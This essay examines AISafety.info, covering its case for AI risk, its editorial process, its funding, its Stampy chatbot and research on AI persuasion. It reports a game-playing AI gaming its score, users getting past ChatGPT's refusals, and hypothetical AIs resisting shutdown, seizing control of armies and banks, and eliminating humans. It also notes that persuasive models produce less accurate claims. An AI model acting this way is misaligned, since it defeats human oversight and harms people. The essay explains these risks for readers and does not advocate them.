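AISafety.info starts with the speed of AI progress. People were once amazed when a computer won at chess or Go, but now they hardly notice when AI passes another milestone. The leading companies are betting fortunes on building AI that matches human abilities within a decade, perhaps "before you next need to renew your passport". Such an AI could also do AI research, so it might quickly lead to superintelligence, which the site compares to the whole team of geniuses from the Manhattan Project working a thousand times as fast.

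The next step in the argument is that developers don't know how these systems work inside, much as examining individual neurons wouldn't show how a brain forms a thought. So they adjust a system until its behaviour looks right and hope it stays right in new situations.

To show what can go wrong, the article describes an AI that researchers trained to get a high score in *Coast Runners*, a boat-racing game. They expected it to win races, but it went round in a loop collecting power-ups. The AI learned what its training rewarded, and the mistake was to reward the score, though AISafety.info presents the example as a gap between the goals people intend to give an AI and the goals it learns. The article's other example shows that gap better. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, such as how to make weapons, and within days users had found ways of asking that got past the refusals.

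The next step in the argument is that the harder a system pursues a target, the more it sacrifices whatever the target leaves out. Companies built social media to hold people's attention, not to damage teenagers' mental health, and schools that chase test scores can take the joy out of learning. A superhuman AI told to make people happy might do it by altering their brain chemistry.

Like the orange-peeling robot Peelie, an AI whose only goal is to keep someone supplied with coffee ends up seeking land, transport and protection from being switched off. The article admits that this example is contrived and adds a goal someone might actually choose, reducing global conflict. The AI begins by mediating disputes, then runs propaganda campaigns to win public support and gradually takes control of armed forces, banks and communications. Each step would look beneficial by itself. If the AI didn't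 share human values, it could then reduce conflict further by heavily dosing everyone with heroin.

AISafety.info gives two reasons people might not survive an AI takeover. They could get in the AI's way, and it might remove them as farmers remove pests. Or it might take the resources they need without attacking them. The article's example is *Homo sapiens*, who gradually took over the best territories until other human species had nowhere left to thrive.

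The longer introduction has 14 articles in four parts and covers much of the same material. AISafety.info summarises each part as a claim. The first three follow the usual argument from smarter AI to possible extinction, and the last is that humanity needs to "get our act together". Each article takes three to five minutes to read, and some are neatly linked. *Human-level is not the limit* ends by introducing the word "superintelligence" and remarking that such AI could follow soon after human-level AI, which is the subject of *The road from human level to superintelligent AI may be short*.

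Readers' comments led to some changes. After one reader questioned a statement about self-driving cars, a team member at AISafety.info removed it until there was time to check it. The statement's writer had relied mostly on statistics from the robotaxi company Waymo and stories from people in San Francisco. Another reader objected that Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, doesn't specifically collect experts' predictions. The team member agreed to make this clear but wanted to keep the forecasts because Metaculus had a good record. Someone else suggested putting replies to objections in collapsible sections.

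### A test of the editorial policy

*A case for AI safety* also shows how the team handles disputed claims, such as the claim that an AI takeover would kill everyone. In the summary at the top, the team acknowledges that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI and whether that would lead to humanity's demise. But the relevant section is headed "AI Takeover Leads to Human Extinction". It compares humanity to a novice who plays a chess grandmaster and will inevitably lose, though no one knows exactly how.

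The section doesn't discuss reasons an AI might let people live, such as caring about them a little. The team knew this objection, because they had partly conceded it in their reply about Peelie. Someone who reads only this article won't see that concession.

Later in the article, the team names eight people who have voiced concern, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies. It gives those who disagree one sentence, without names, saying that some think human-level AI is many decades away and others think people can control it like any other technology. The article then refers to a "growing consensus among experts". It therefore mentions the other positions without adequately representing them. The team had said the introductions would present its own beliefs, so it may never have meant to apply the policy to them in full. The policy also covers only disagreements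 among AI safety researchers, which probably excludes critics who think the whole field is misguided.

The team comes closer to keeping its other promise, not to advocate particular policies. It reports that a growing number of people see slowing or stopping AI development as a necessary first step, and adds that nobody can yet enforce a pause across companies and countries. It doesn't ask readers to support one. It complains that safety research has too little money and too few people, and hopes that better understanding will create the will to "demand better safeguards". Supporters of very different laws could share that political aim.

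### The front page in 2026

The front page now introduces the argument before the questions. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves the page's text from 20 March 2026, which opens, "Smarter-than-human AI may come soon. It could lead to human extinction." Below this are two links worded as a surprised or doubtful visitor might put them, "Wait, AI will do what?" and "I need more arguments". The text does not mention the video that the team had planned for this page fourteen months earlier.

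Four articles appear near the second link, covering how fast AI is advancing, whether it may pursue goals, whether it could win a conflict with humanity, and how worried the experts are. The article on why AI's goals may not match ours isn't among them, although the prediction of conflict depends on that claim. Doubters can ask for more arguments, but unlike visitors to Gates and Trötzmüller's walkthrough, they aren't asked which step they reject.

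Visitors can ask questions of the site's chatbot, which has inherited the name Stampy. One of the suggested questions is "Are AIs conscious?" Further down, the page links to more advanced sections on forecasts, alignment research and AI governance, and the footer lists writing, coding and donating as ways to help.

The collection behind this page has kept growing. According to its cross-posted introduction, AISafety.info had more than 300 other articles, and Alignment Research Feed, which lists new writing on AI safety, includes an answer from 26 February 2026 called "What is a representation theorem?" These theorems give the conditions under which a person's preferences among uncertain outcomes fit a single numerical scale. A student starting to read alignment research might ask about them, though few people who click on "Wait, AI will do what?" are likely to.

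## Who writes AI Safety Info and who pays for it

Volunteers and a few paid editors write the answers on AI Safety Info. The site's guide for people joining a weekend writing event in June 2023 explains how they do it.

### How a question becomes an answer

In the guide's example, someone who wants to write about Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its environment, first searches the site for the term. If no finished answer appears, they can click "I'm asking something else" to find unfinished ones to work on. Writers can also take a question from the full list on Coda if its status is "Not started", "In progress" or "Bulletpoint sketch". If they think of a new question, they ask on Discord whether it suits the site.

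In *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations* (2023), the AISafety.info team said one of its paid writers would work on any question that people submitted through the search box.

A writer claims a question by signing a table and leaving a comment on the document, so that two people don't write the same answer. A writer who finds an abandoned draft there can move it below a line marked "Scratchpad" and start again. Most answers are a few paragraphs long, with links to other resources. Under the guide, writers could use a language model for the first draft if they said so in a comment and took responsibility for any fabrications. They were not supposed to try this unless they knew the subject well enough to notice them, which was a demanding condition for a project that also recruited people who were still learning it.

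The writer then opens a discussion thread on Discord and tags @feedback, a group whose members suggest improvements. After a lot of feedback, when the writer is highly confident in the answer, they tag @reviewer, which is the usual route to publication. The guide refers writers to style guidelines and existing articles but has no checklist for deciding when an answer is ready, so a lot depends on the reviewer. During the event, each answer had one main author with the final say over its contents, though the team could still change the text before publishing it.

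The same document stays in use after publication, and readers can add comments directly to it through the edit button. At the soft launch in October 2023, AISafety.info said it would use these comments to improve the answers, and offered to hold calls with specialists willing to advise on their own field. Anyone can point out an error, but it isn't corrected until an editor looks at the document.

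### Volunteers, write-a-thons and fellowships

Volunteers built the website and wrote many of the early answers. People could ask to edit the documents they were writing directly, and those who contributed enough could earn the right to edit every document.

The team also held weekend "write-a-thons". AISafety.info ran the first with the research group Apart Research on 16–18 June 2023. It offered prizes of $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the four best entries and $200 for one serious entry chosen at random. AISafety.info announced another for 25–28 August and held a third on 6–9 October, after the soft launch.

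The June event was mainly a way to recruit for the team's paid programme. The team used the entries to choose people, and according to the guide, it mostly wasn't trying to get articles published on the site that weekend. Entrants had to rank the people who had helped them most with editing, and someone who had been useful to others could apply without submitting an article.

The paid programme was called a distillation fellowship, meaning that fellows would rewrite research and forum debate as short, plain answers. According to AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the first round offered up to five people $2,500 a month each for three months of full-time editing, or a little over $14 an hour for a 40-hour week. Applicants had until 6 March 2023 to show their ability by writing answers and commenting on other people's. The second round ran from 3 July to 2 October, with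 the same pay and at least five places.

Volunteers originally wrote some of the 280 answers online at the soft launch, and the fellows spent part of their time improving those.

### What each visitor cost

Rick Schwall, of the organisation Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, had approached the team and offered to fund the first fellowship. In autumn 2023 the team applied for more money on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. The application, AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, lists about $46,000 from Schwall's organisation and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to protect humanity's future, both for writing fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for one more fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay software developers. The team had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

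According to the application, new money would go first to more fellowships. With larger amounts, the team might hire developers and a chief executive to direct them. The application doesn't include a cost for each part of the plan.

In mid-2023 the site had about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its web addresses. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, reported 15,000 for the 30 days before the soft launch. The two counts may not cover the same addresses, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that traffic fell. Both date from around the time of the second fellowship, so they can be used to estimate the cost per visitor.

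| Monthly spending | Cost per visitor at 20,000 a month | Cost per visitor at 15,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Five fellows, $12,500 | $0.63 | $0.83 |
| The two grants spread over six months, about $16,700 | $0.83 | $1.11 |
| Ten fellows, $25,000 | $1.25 | $1.67 |

The first row uses the minimum number of fellows, and the last uses the top of the application's range of "five to ten people". All three rows leave out the volunteers' time. They also spread the whole cost of writing over only the people who visited during that period, although later visitors would read the same answers. On the other hand, a unique visitor may have left after a few seconds, and most of these people might have come even if nobody had written anything new that summer.

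### Is it worth paying for?

The team's theory of change, meaning its account of how the work would do good, was that newcomers need help finding the right material, and that giving this help takes knowledge that is itself hard to find. The team expected that a single site anyone could send anyone to would get more people started in AI safety and reduce the time experienced people spent guiding them. It also argued that ordinary FAQs are either so long that readers can't find their question or too short to answer it. The site's search function and expanding boxes were meant to solve this, though some readers later got lost in the boxes.

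Writing the answers was also meant to train future researchers, so some of the money paid for the writers' own education. When asked whether earlier contests for AI safety writing had inspired the fellowship, a team member replied that those contests had no clear outlet for the results. This project had a website and, through Miles, a way to send many people to it.

The team itself raised the most specific doubts in its Manifund application. It said the site might never attract enough readers to justify its cost, or never become good enough for a full launch. Even a popular site could do harm if the views it explained turned out to be wrong. It might also convince people that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard. This last risk seems serious to me because those readers would have a reason to build powerful AI sooner.

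Rachel Weinberg, commenting on the application, asked how long visitors stayed, who they were and how the site helped them. She also asked whether it did anything that Miles's YouTube channel didn't. Kaas cited 15,000 visitors but thought this was a poor guide to the longer term. He suggested that a website could cover more topics, link to more resources and suit people who prefer reading to watching. Someone else asked on a forum how many visitors ended up wanting to get involved, but received only traffic figures in reply.

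That missing number matters much more than the cost of a visit. At 83 cents per visitor, each person who takes up safety work because of the site costs $830 if one visitor in a thousand does so, and $83,000 if one in a hundred thousand does. The first would be a bargain, but the second is more than twice the $37,500 that five fellows were paid in total for three months.

The funders' refusals are weak evidence either way, because money was short. Lightspeed received about 600 requests for a total of around $150 million, and one of its evaluators expected it to distribute $5 million to $10 million. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, that the fund had become more selective at the end of 2022 because less money was available. By July 2023 the fund had about one month's spending in reserve and had put on hold roughly 40%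 of the grants above its new bar. Gavin Leech, who distributes money through Manifund, named AISafety.info and three other groups that bring newcomers into the field, and said that three of the four struggled for funding.

### The appeal to keep Stampy alive

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors such as Jaan Tallinn, recommended $60,000 for the site. That would cover five months at the team's usual spending, which it later gave as $12,000 a month. The fund's 2025 list has no grant to the site itself, but includes $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a charity that helps maintain the site. The charity was involved in about 15 projects when the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) gave it $99,330 for a year's work.

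AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an appeal for $40,000, begins "Stampy is about to die". The team had halved its spending to $6,000 a month and was down to what it called a skeleton crew. At that rate $40,000 would have lasted nearly seven months, but the team expected it to last three or four, so it evidently meant to return to its usual spending.

The appeal is undated, but it had raised $375 from five supporters by 15 February 2026, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, AISafety.info's main donation page. It probably began no earlier than 2025, because the team promises in it to finish a video with Miles and was still collecting comments on a script for one in January 2025. By May 2026 the total had risen to $395, enough to pay for about two days of the skeleton crew's work.

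The team said that, whatever happened, it would finish the video and an improved chatbot that MIRI was happy with. Everything else depended on donations, including more videos, translations, outreach events and "of course" more articles. Paid writing was therefore the first part of the upkeep to be cut. It didn't stop completely, since the answer about representation theorems appeared eleven days after the February total. But neither list includes correcting old answers, which someone has to do even if nobody writes new ones.

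Some of this work could go back to volunteers. In April 2026 *Volunteer projects*, a list prepared for the AI safety directory AISafety.com, still described AISafety.info as active and asked people to suggest changes through the Google documents. The suggestions are free, but checking them takes an editor's time. Even before the cuts, the site needed more help with the subjects that are hardest to keep up with. A contributor to the site, replying to *What AI posts do you want distilled?*, had asked for help with research agendas, AI policy, forecasts and what the most powerful current models can do.

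The appeal failed, but the project found money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 round on 22 April and had finished its recommendations by mid-November. They include two grants to the site, worth $162,000 in total, from Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That would cover about thirteen months of the team's usual spending, or just over two years at the skeleton crew's rate. The fund expected its main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its original estimate, so the site's recovery may be partly due to an unusually generous year.

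The recommendations also include up to $26,000 in matching money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* explains that funders pay this only as other people donate, at a rate such as $2 for every $1 they give. At that rate, the team would have to raise $13,000 from other donors to receive the full amount, about 33 times what its appeal had raised by May. The rest of the recommended money is for general support, so the team can choose how to split it between making new videos and checking its existing answers.

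## AI Safety Info's chatbot

Visitors will always ask some questions that the volunteers' articles don't cover. In its Manifund application, AISafety.info planned to leave this "long tail" of uncommon questions to a chatbot. For example, one visitor from São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI that badly wanted to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective. Bostrom's argument that a machine has reason to protect its current goal answers this, but a newcomer wouldn't know where to find it.

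In *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, forum user ArthurB offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could guide newcomers through common misunderstandings. By April 2023, AISafety.info had five prototypes to demonstrate, including its own. The team wanted a bot that didn't invent things, cited its sources and matched the reader's level. It based the version it launched on AlignmentSearch, another of the five prototypes, built by three students at McGill University.

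### From a question to a cited answer

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and is hard to trace to a source. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first finds relevant passages in a chosen collection of documents and gives them to the model with the question. The AISafety.info team explained its version in a launch post, *AI Safety Chatbot*.

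The software copies articles from the chosen sources, extracts the text and stores it in a database, checking that the details recorded about each article are valid. It then splits the text into fixed-size chunks. In AlignmentSearch, according to *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, each chunk was about 220 tokens, or roughly 165 words, and included the article's author and title. A user could therefore ask for Paul Christiano's view of a subject and get passages he had written, even if the text itself didn't mention his name.

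Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. It does the same to the visitor's question, and the software looks for the chunks whose lists are closest. A common way to compare two lists is to treat them as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with lists of only two numbers, if the question is (3, 4) and a passage is (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0, so the software would choose the first passage.

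Finally, the software puts the best chunks into a prompt with the question and instructions on citing sources, and the language model writes an answer.

A tester asked AlignmentSearch, "Why do people think AI is an existential risk?" The software found passages from at least three sources and passed them to ChatGPT. The answer began with the claim that a superintelligent AI able to keep improving itself might turn humans into paperclips, and cited the first source. It cited the same source for the view that the danger is too vague or unlikely to matter much. It then cited the second source for the claim that technical safety research is necessary, and the third for the claim that human power might grow quickly without increasing existential risk.

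Every sentence had a citation, but the last two didn't answer the question, and the first didn't explain why a superintelligence would want paperclips. The search had found passages about existential risk, which a teacher wouldn't always choose for a beginner. The tester complained that the bot had trouble with basic questions. The students agreed that it sometimes did, and planned to favour Stampy's human-written answers in the search.

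### What the team added

AISafety.info's version had human-written pop-up definitions of terms such as "Goodhart's law", like those on the main site. Readers could also choose from three difficulty levels. The bot used the same passages for all three and changed only the instructions to the model, so a beginner might get a simplified version of a passage written for researchers when a different passage would have been more useful.

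Under each generated answer, the bot suggested follow-up questions that volunteers had already answered. The volunteers' answers had a darker background, so readers could tell which text a person had written. The team also set up software to fetch new articles regularly from selected sources, and let users suggest others.

At launch, the model always wrote the first answer itself. AISafety.info's undated *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes a more cautious rule, under which Stampy gives a human-written answer if there is one and generates its own only if nothing matches. This makes sense because an editor has already checked the human-written answer, but it only works if Stampy can recognise that two differently worded questions are the same. In June 2024 someone typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated answer although the site had a human-written one, so either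 the rule came later or the matching failed.

### How the sources shape the answers

Citations reduce invented claims because the model has real text to summarise, which leaves fewer gaps to fill, and because readers can check the result against the original. But the model can still misrepresent a passage, combine two authors' views into one that neither holds, or add something from its training and put a citation after it. The source may also be wrong. AISafety.info warns that Stampy will sometimes make things up and advises readers to check the sources if in doubt, but this advice doesn't help readers who don't suspect an error.

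The choice of documents matters at least as much. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which describes the collection, lists the site's own answers, research papers, readings from a course on AI safety, and blogs including AI Impacts and Cold Takes. AlignmentSearch's collection also included LessWrong posts, except those with negative karma, meaning that votes against them outweighed votes for them. This filter removes a lot of nonsense, but it may also remove good criticism that the forum disliked. Most of these writers take the danger seriously, so a sceptic who asks for the best case against AI risk may get a summary of that case as worried people describe it. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would be accurate.

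AlignmentSearch's collection stopped at June 2022. The automatic intake was supposed to solve this, and the team said its bot would always be able to use newer information. But a reader of *AI Safety Chatbot* later noticed that the dataset hadn't been updated and that the bot didn't seem to know some current AI safety websites. This is a serious fault because two-year-old answers about what AI can do are usually wrong.

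### What visitors did with it

The team doesn't seem to have published a measure of how often Stampy's answers are correct. At launch, it kept logs but had no process for finding feedback in them. Readers could report a bad answer through a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, but they had to give an email address and paste in their question, the answer and its citations, which few casual visitors are likely to do.

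The best evidence of use is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, informal notes by someone who watched screen recordings of people using the bot from early June to the beginning of August 2024. Most of the early users were the site's developers, and many visits were very short. Some people chose a suggested question and apparently read the answer, but fewer went on to a second question.

Some outsiders asked sincere questions, including the one from São Paulo. A game programmer in Cape Town wanted advice about moving into AI safety. Someone in Iowa asked about "non-zero sum-ness" as a principle for alignment, and had to rephrase the question a few times before Stampy interpreted it correctly. The replies to all of these seemed satisfactory to the reviewer. People also used the bot in Spanish and Chinese, languages in which a small team could hardly have written hundreds of articles. This is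 only modest evidence that the bot could handle unusual questions, because one person judged the answers and doesn't seem to have checked the citations.

The recordings also showed faults. A question about whether AI will kill everyone produced an error message, and one about why people expect AI to become much smarter than humans got no reply for several minutes. Some answers began "Based on the sources provided", although no one had provided any. The reviewer traced nearly all the strange answers to one bug in how the software summarised the conversation, and found a fix. By then the bot ran on Anthropic's Claude instead of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and it sometimes introduced itself as Claude.

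In October 2025 someone from the project wrote, in a comment on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, that the bot had become much better at unusual questions, especially in a test version. They thought its answers were still too dense for the average person, and that the team hadn't managed to get it to act curious about what users believed. In May 2026 AISafety.info's fundraising appeal still listed the improved bot, which was meant to satisfy MIRI, as unfinished. Nobody seems to have announced MIRI's approval since.

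### A rival built to persuade

The comment was a reply to Mikhail Samin, who had just announced his own chatbot. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin (2025) invited readers to tell it why they thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone. Users enter their age and profession, and the chatbot adjusts its explanation to suit. Samin said AI Safety Info wanted a bot that could link to sources, whereas he wanted one that was persuasive and could make valid arguments against many views. He considered about a third of his chatbot's responses "basically perfect".

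Samin's bot asks people how helpful a message was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46 out of 10, with a median of 5. In a fundraising pitch, AIGSI and AISGF, the organisations behind the bot, told donors that users had on average moved nearly halfway toward completely changing their minds. The ratings don't support this, because the scale starts by measuring helpfulness and ends by measuring persuasion. Someone who found the message fairly useful but still disagreed could have given it a 5. Also, nobody asked users what they believed beforehand. Samin pointed out that some of the zeros came from people who were already convinced, which would make the average too low.

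One commenter told the bot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, and should stop. The bot kept trying to convince the commenter that all six were loaded, even though the commenter already agreed about what to do and the evidence doesn't justify that certainty. Another commenter asked whether a chatbot would be just as good at convincing people that AI is no great risk. Testing this would be a useful control, because if a bot can argue either side equally well, its persuasiveness is no evidence of which side is right.

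### Experiments on persuasion by conversation

Researchers have tested AI persuasion much more carefully on other subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For one of the two models, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

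The conversations averaged nine minutes, so they could also contain far more information than 200 words. The extra information seems to have mattered a great deal. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point.

But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because telling another model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

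*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. These included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. Some of the debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

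| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. In a separate test, AI got people to donate an average of nearly 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

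Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chatbots were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On one immigration policy, chatbots raised the share of supporters by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a minute or less. The fact-heavy instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less so.

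In the experiment most relevant to a FAQ, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people explain a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI try to talk them out of it. They varied one feature of the AI's attempt at a time. The attempt still worked when the AI's replies were half as long, when it was told to inform instead of persuade, and when people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. It also worked when people received a single message about their reasons instead of a conversation. Only removing the facts and arguments weakened it substantially.

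This suggests that, to change someone's mind, a bot like Stampy would need good evidence about that person's particular doubt, but not charm or a long conversation. A written answer can also provide that evidence if the reader finds the right one. But the evidence often plainly contradicts popular conspiracy theories, while experts disagree on forecasts of an AI catastrophe, and no collection of documents contains the facts that would settle them.

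None of these experiments was about AI risk. The participants were also paid, whereas many of Stampy's visitors left almost at once. The Harvard event with Soares changed people's estimates of the risk, but the audience was listening to two humans. Even if a chatbot could do the same, people might not get better at judging the subject for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations weakened false beliefs without building a lasting ability to recognise them.

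The results on accuracy do apply to AI Safety Info's choice between informing and persuading. A team that kept whichever version changed the most minds could end up with a less truthful bot, and users might not notice. In the experiments with debaters, people were about as likely to feel that a persuader had made things up whether few or many of the persuader's claims were false. Links to sources are a partial defence because they give a suspicious reader something to check.

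### Competition from general assistants

Soon after the launch, a reader pointed to a custom version of ChatGPT that used the site's questions and answers, but said AI Safety Info's own bot showed its sources more accurately. Someone later asked in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* whether other tools had superseded the bot, but no one answered that question.

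General assistants now do much of what Stampy does. They search the web, cite pages and explain things at whatever level a user asks for, and hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week. Someone with an unusual doubt about AI is more likely to ask one of them than to look for a specialist site. Stampy still has a collection that people chose for the subject, and answers that volunteers wrote and reviewed. Those could make it more reliable, but nobody seems to have put the same questions to Stampy and a general assistant and compared the answers. General assistants can also search AI Safety Info, so the volunteers' articles may reach people who never open the site's own chatbot.

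## The online answers to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, split their explanation between a book and a website. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Each chapter ends with a code that links to a web page of common questions and longer discussions.

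In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the web page for the book's introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares say the online material is "not designed to be read end-to-end". They wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the whole core argument. The website is for readers with a particular question or objection, who can submit it if they don't find it there.

MIRI thanks "Mitch, Rob" and the rest of its communications team for assembling the answers, and its governance researchers for help with a draft treaty. But the answers present the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who write as "we" and once as "I (Yudkowsky)". They defend one position, whereas AI Safety Info tries to reflect the views of researchers in general.

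Several chapter pages begin with a list of questions that the site skips because the book answers them. The list for chapter 1, on the page *Humanity's Special Power*, includes what intelligence is and whether machines can become smarter than humans. The list for chapter 6, on *We'd Lose*, includes how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer. These are among the first questions newcomers ask, and MIRI's old FAQ dealt with similar ones for free. A reader without the book gets detailed replies to secondary doubts but has to buy or borrow the book for answers to the basic questions.

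### Fourteen questions about how AI works

Chapter 2 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about how developers make modern AI. Its web page, *Grown, Not Crafted*, leaves the basic explanation to the book, including what gradient descent is (the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts an AI's internal numbers to improve its results). The page has fourteen questions, each with a one-line answer, a reading time and a full answer that readers can click to open. The table gives them in shortened form.

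| Question | Short answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Why does gradient descent matter? | It explains how engineers can and can't shape AIs | 2 |
| Do experts understand what goes on inside AIs? | No | 12 |
| Is intelligence understandable in principle? | Probably | 1 |
| Doesn't it help that some AIs partly think in English? | Less than one might hope, as the English isn't always faithful | 5 |
| Aren't AIs "just math"? | Only as humans are "just biochemistry" | 3 |
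| Aren't they just predicting the next token (a word or part of one)? | Prediction requires understanding the world | 3 |
| Can they only parrot people? | No, they can already go beyond human data or do without it | 6 |
| Won't they be cold and logical, or lack some spark? | No | 2 |
| Won't they be like the humans in their training data? | Predicting many people takes different machinery from being one | 8 |
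| How could training on human data produce something better than humans? | Perhaps through general skills, better applied | 5 |
| How can people build superhuman AI without understanding intelligence? | Past progress hasn't needed much understanding | 1 |
| Don't hallucinations (confident falsehoods) show that AIs are weak? | They show a limitation and a misalignment | 6 |
| Won't data, electricity or money run out? | Probably not | 2 |
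| Could language models get all the way to superintelligence? | If not, other approaches may soon | 1 |

The fourteen answers take 57 minutes to read, not counting the chapter's extended discussions. One of them, *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, explains why a general reader should learn how language models work. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a lot of disinformation depends on listeners not knowing this.

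People who call AI "just math" or a parrot think it is less capable than the book claims. Others may accept that it is capable but think it is less alien than the book claims, because they expect it to resemble the humans in its training data or are reassured that it thinks in English. Answering all these doubts within a chapter would make its argument hard to follow, so there is a good case for answering them elsewhere.

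### The longest answer

The twelve-minute answer to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* begins with "No." Yudkowsky and Soares then describe how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models, replied that almost anyone in machine learning should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement without proofreading it, called it "clearly incorrect".

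Yudkowsky and Soares add that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have acknowledged how little the field understands its systems. This is strong evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to look as if they understand what they sell. The tone is less helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares call the firm's claim "ridiculous" and imagine researchers asking, "are you crazy?", so a reader with a sincere question has to get through their argument with the firm before learning what researchers do understand.

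The rest of the answer is about interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside an AI mean. It compares the field's progress with how well engineers understood Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Those engineers could have explained every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares say interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate this figure.

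The online answers describe one success in detail. In 2024 people noticed that chatbots said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. They asked the model which number was bigger and looked at which neurons became active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the most active were associated with the 11 September attacks, other dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

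Yudkowsky applauded when he saw this demonstration, because he had never seen anyone find a faulty influence in a language model's thinking and remove it. He also thought the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the objection that engineers obviously understand AI because they wrote the training program and know all the mathematics. They compare this to explaining a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, in terms of quantum fields. The physics would be correct but wouldn't explain what the gears do. This is the most useful part of the answer for a newcomer because it separates two meanings of "understand" that people on both sides mix up.

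How far interpretability still has to go is much less certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to tackle the big problems. If progress doubled every year, the field would need less than six years at the higher estimate and just over twelve at the lower one. They doubt it can catch up at the current pace, because each generation of models is much more complex than the last.

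The answer also does not establish how well people must understand an AI to make it safe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown what it did. To rule out relying on experience in the same way with AI, Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument that the results of tests on weak systems may not apply to strong ones.

The online answers have room for material that an editor would probably cut from a short book. Yudkowsky and Soares recall advising a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, which it didn't do. In a note, they complain that bureaucracies can't work out how to give money to "weirdos". None of this helps answer the question, but only readers who chose to open the answer will see it.

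### Cyborg horses and the story in the book

The chapter 6 page covers attempts to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence, and technologies it might develop. One question is *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* Yudkowsky and Soares again begin with "No." They say that someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but that nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908 in time to compete with the Model T.

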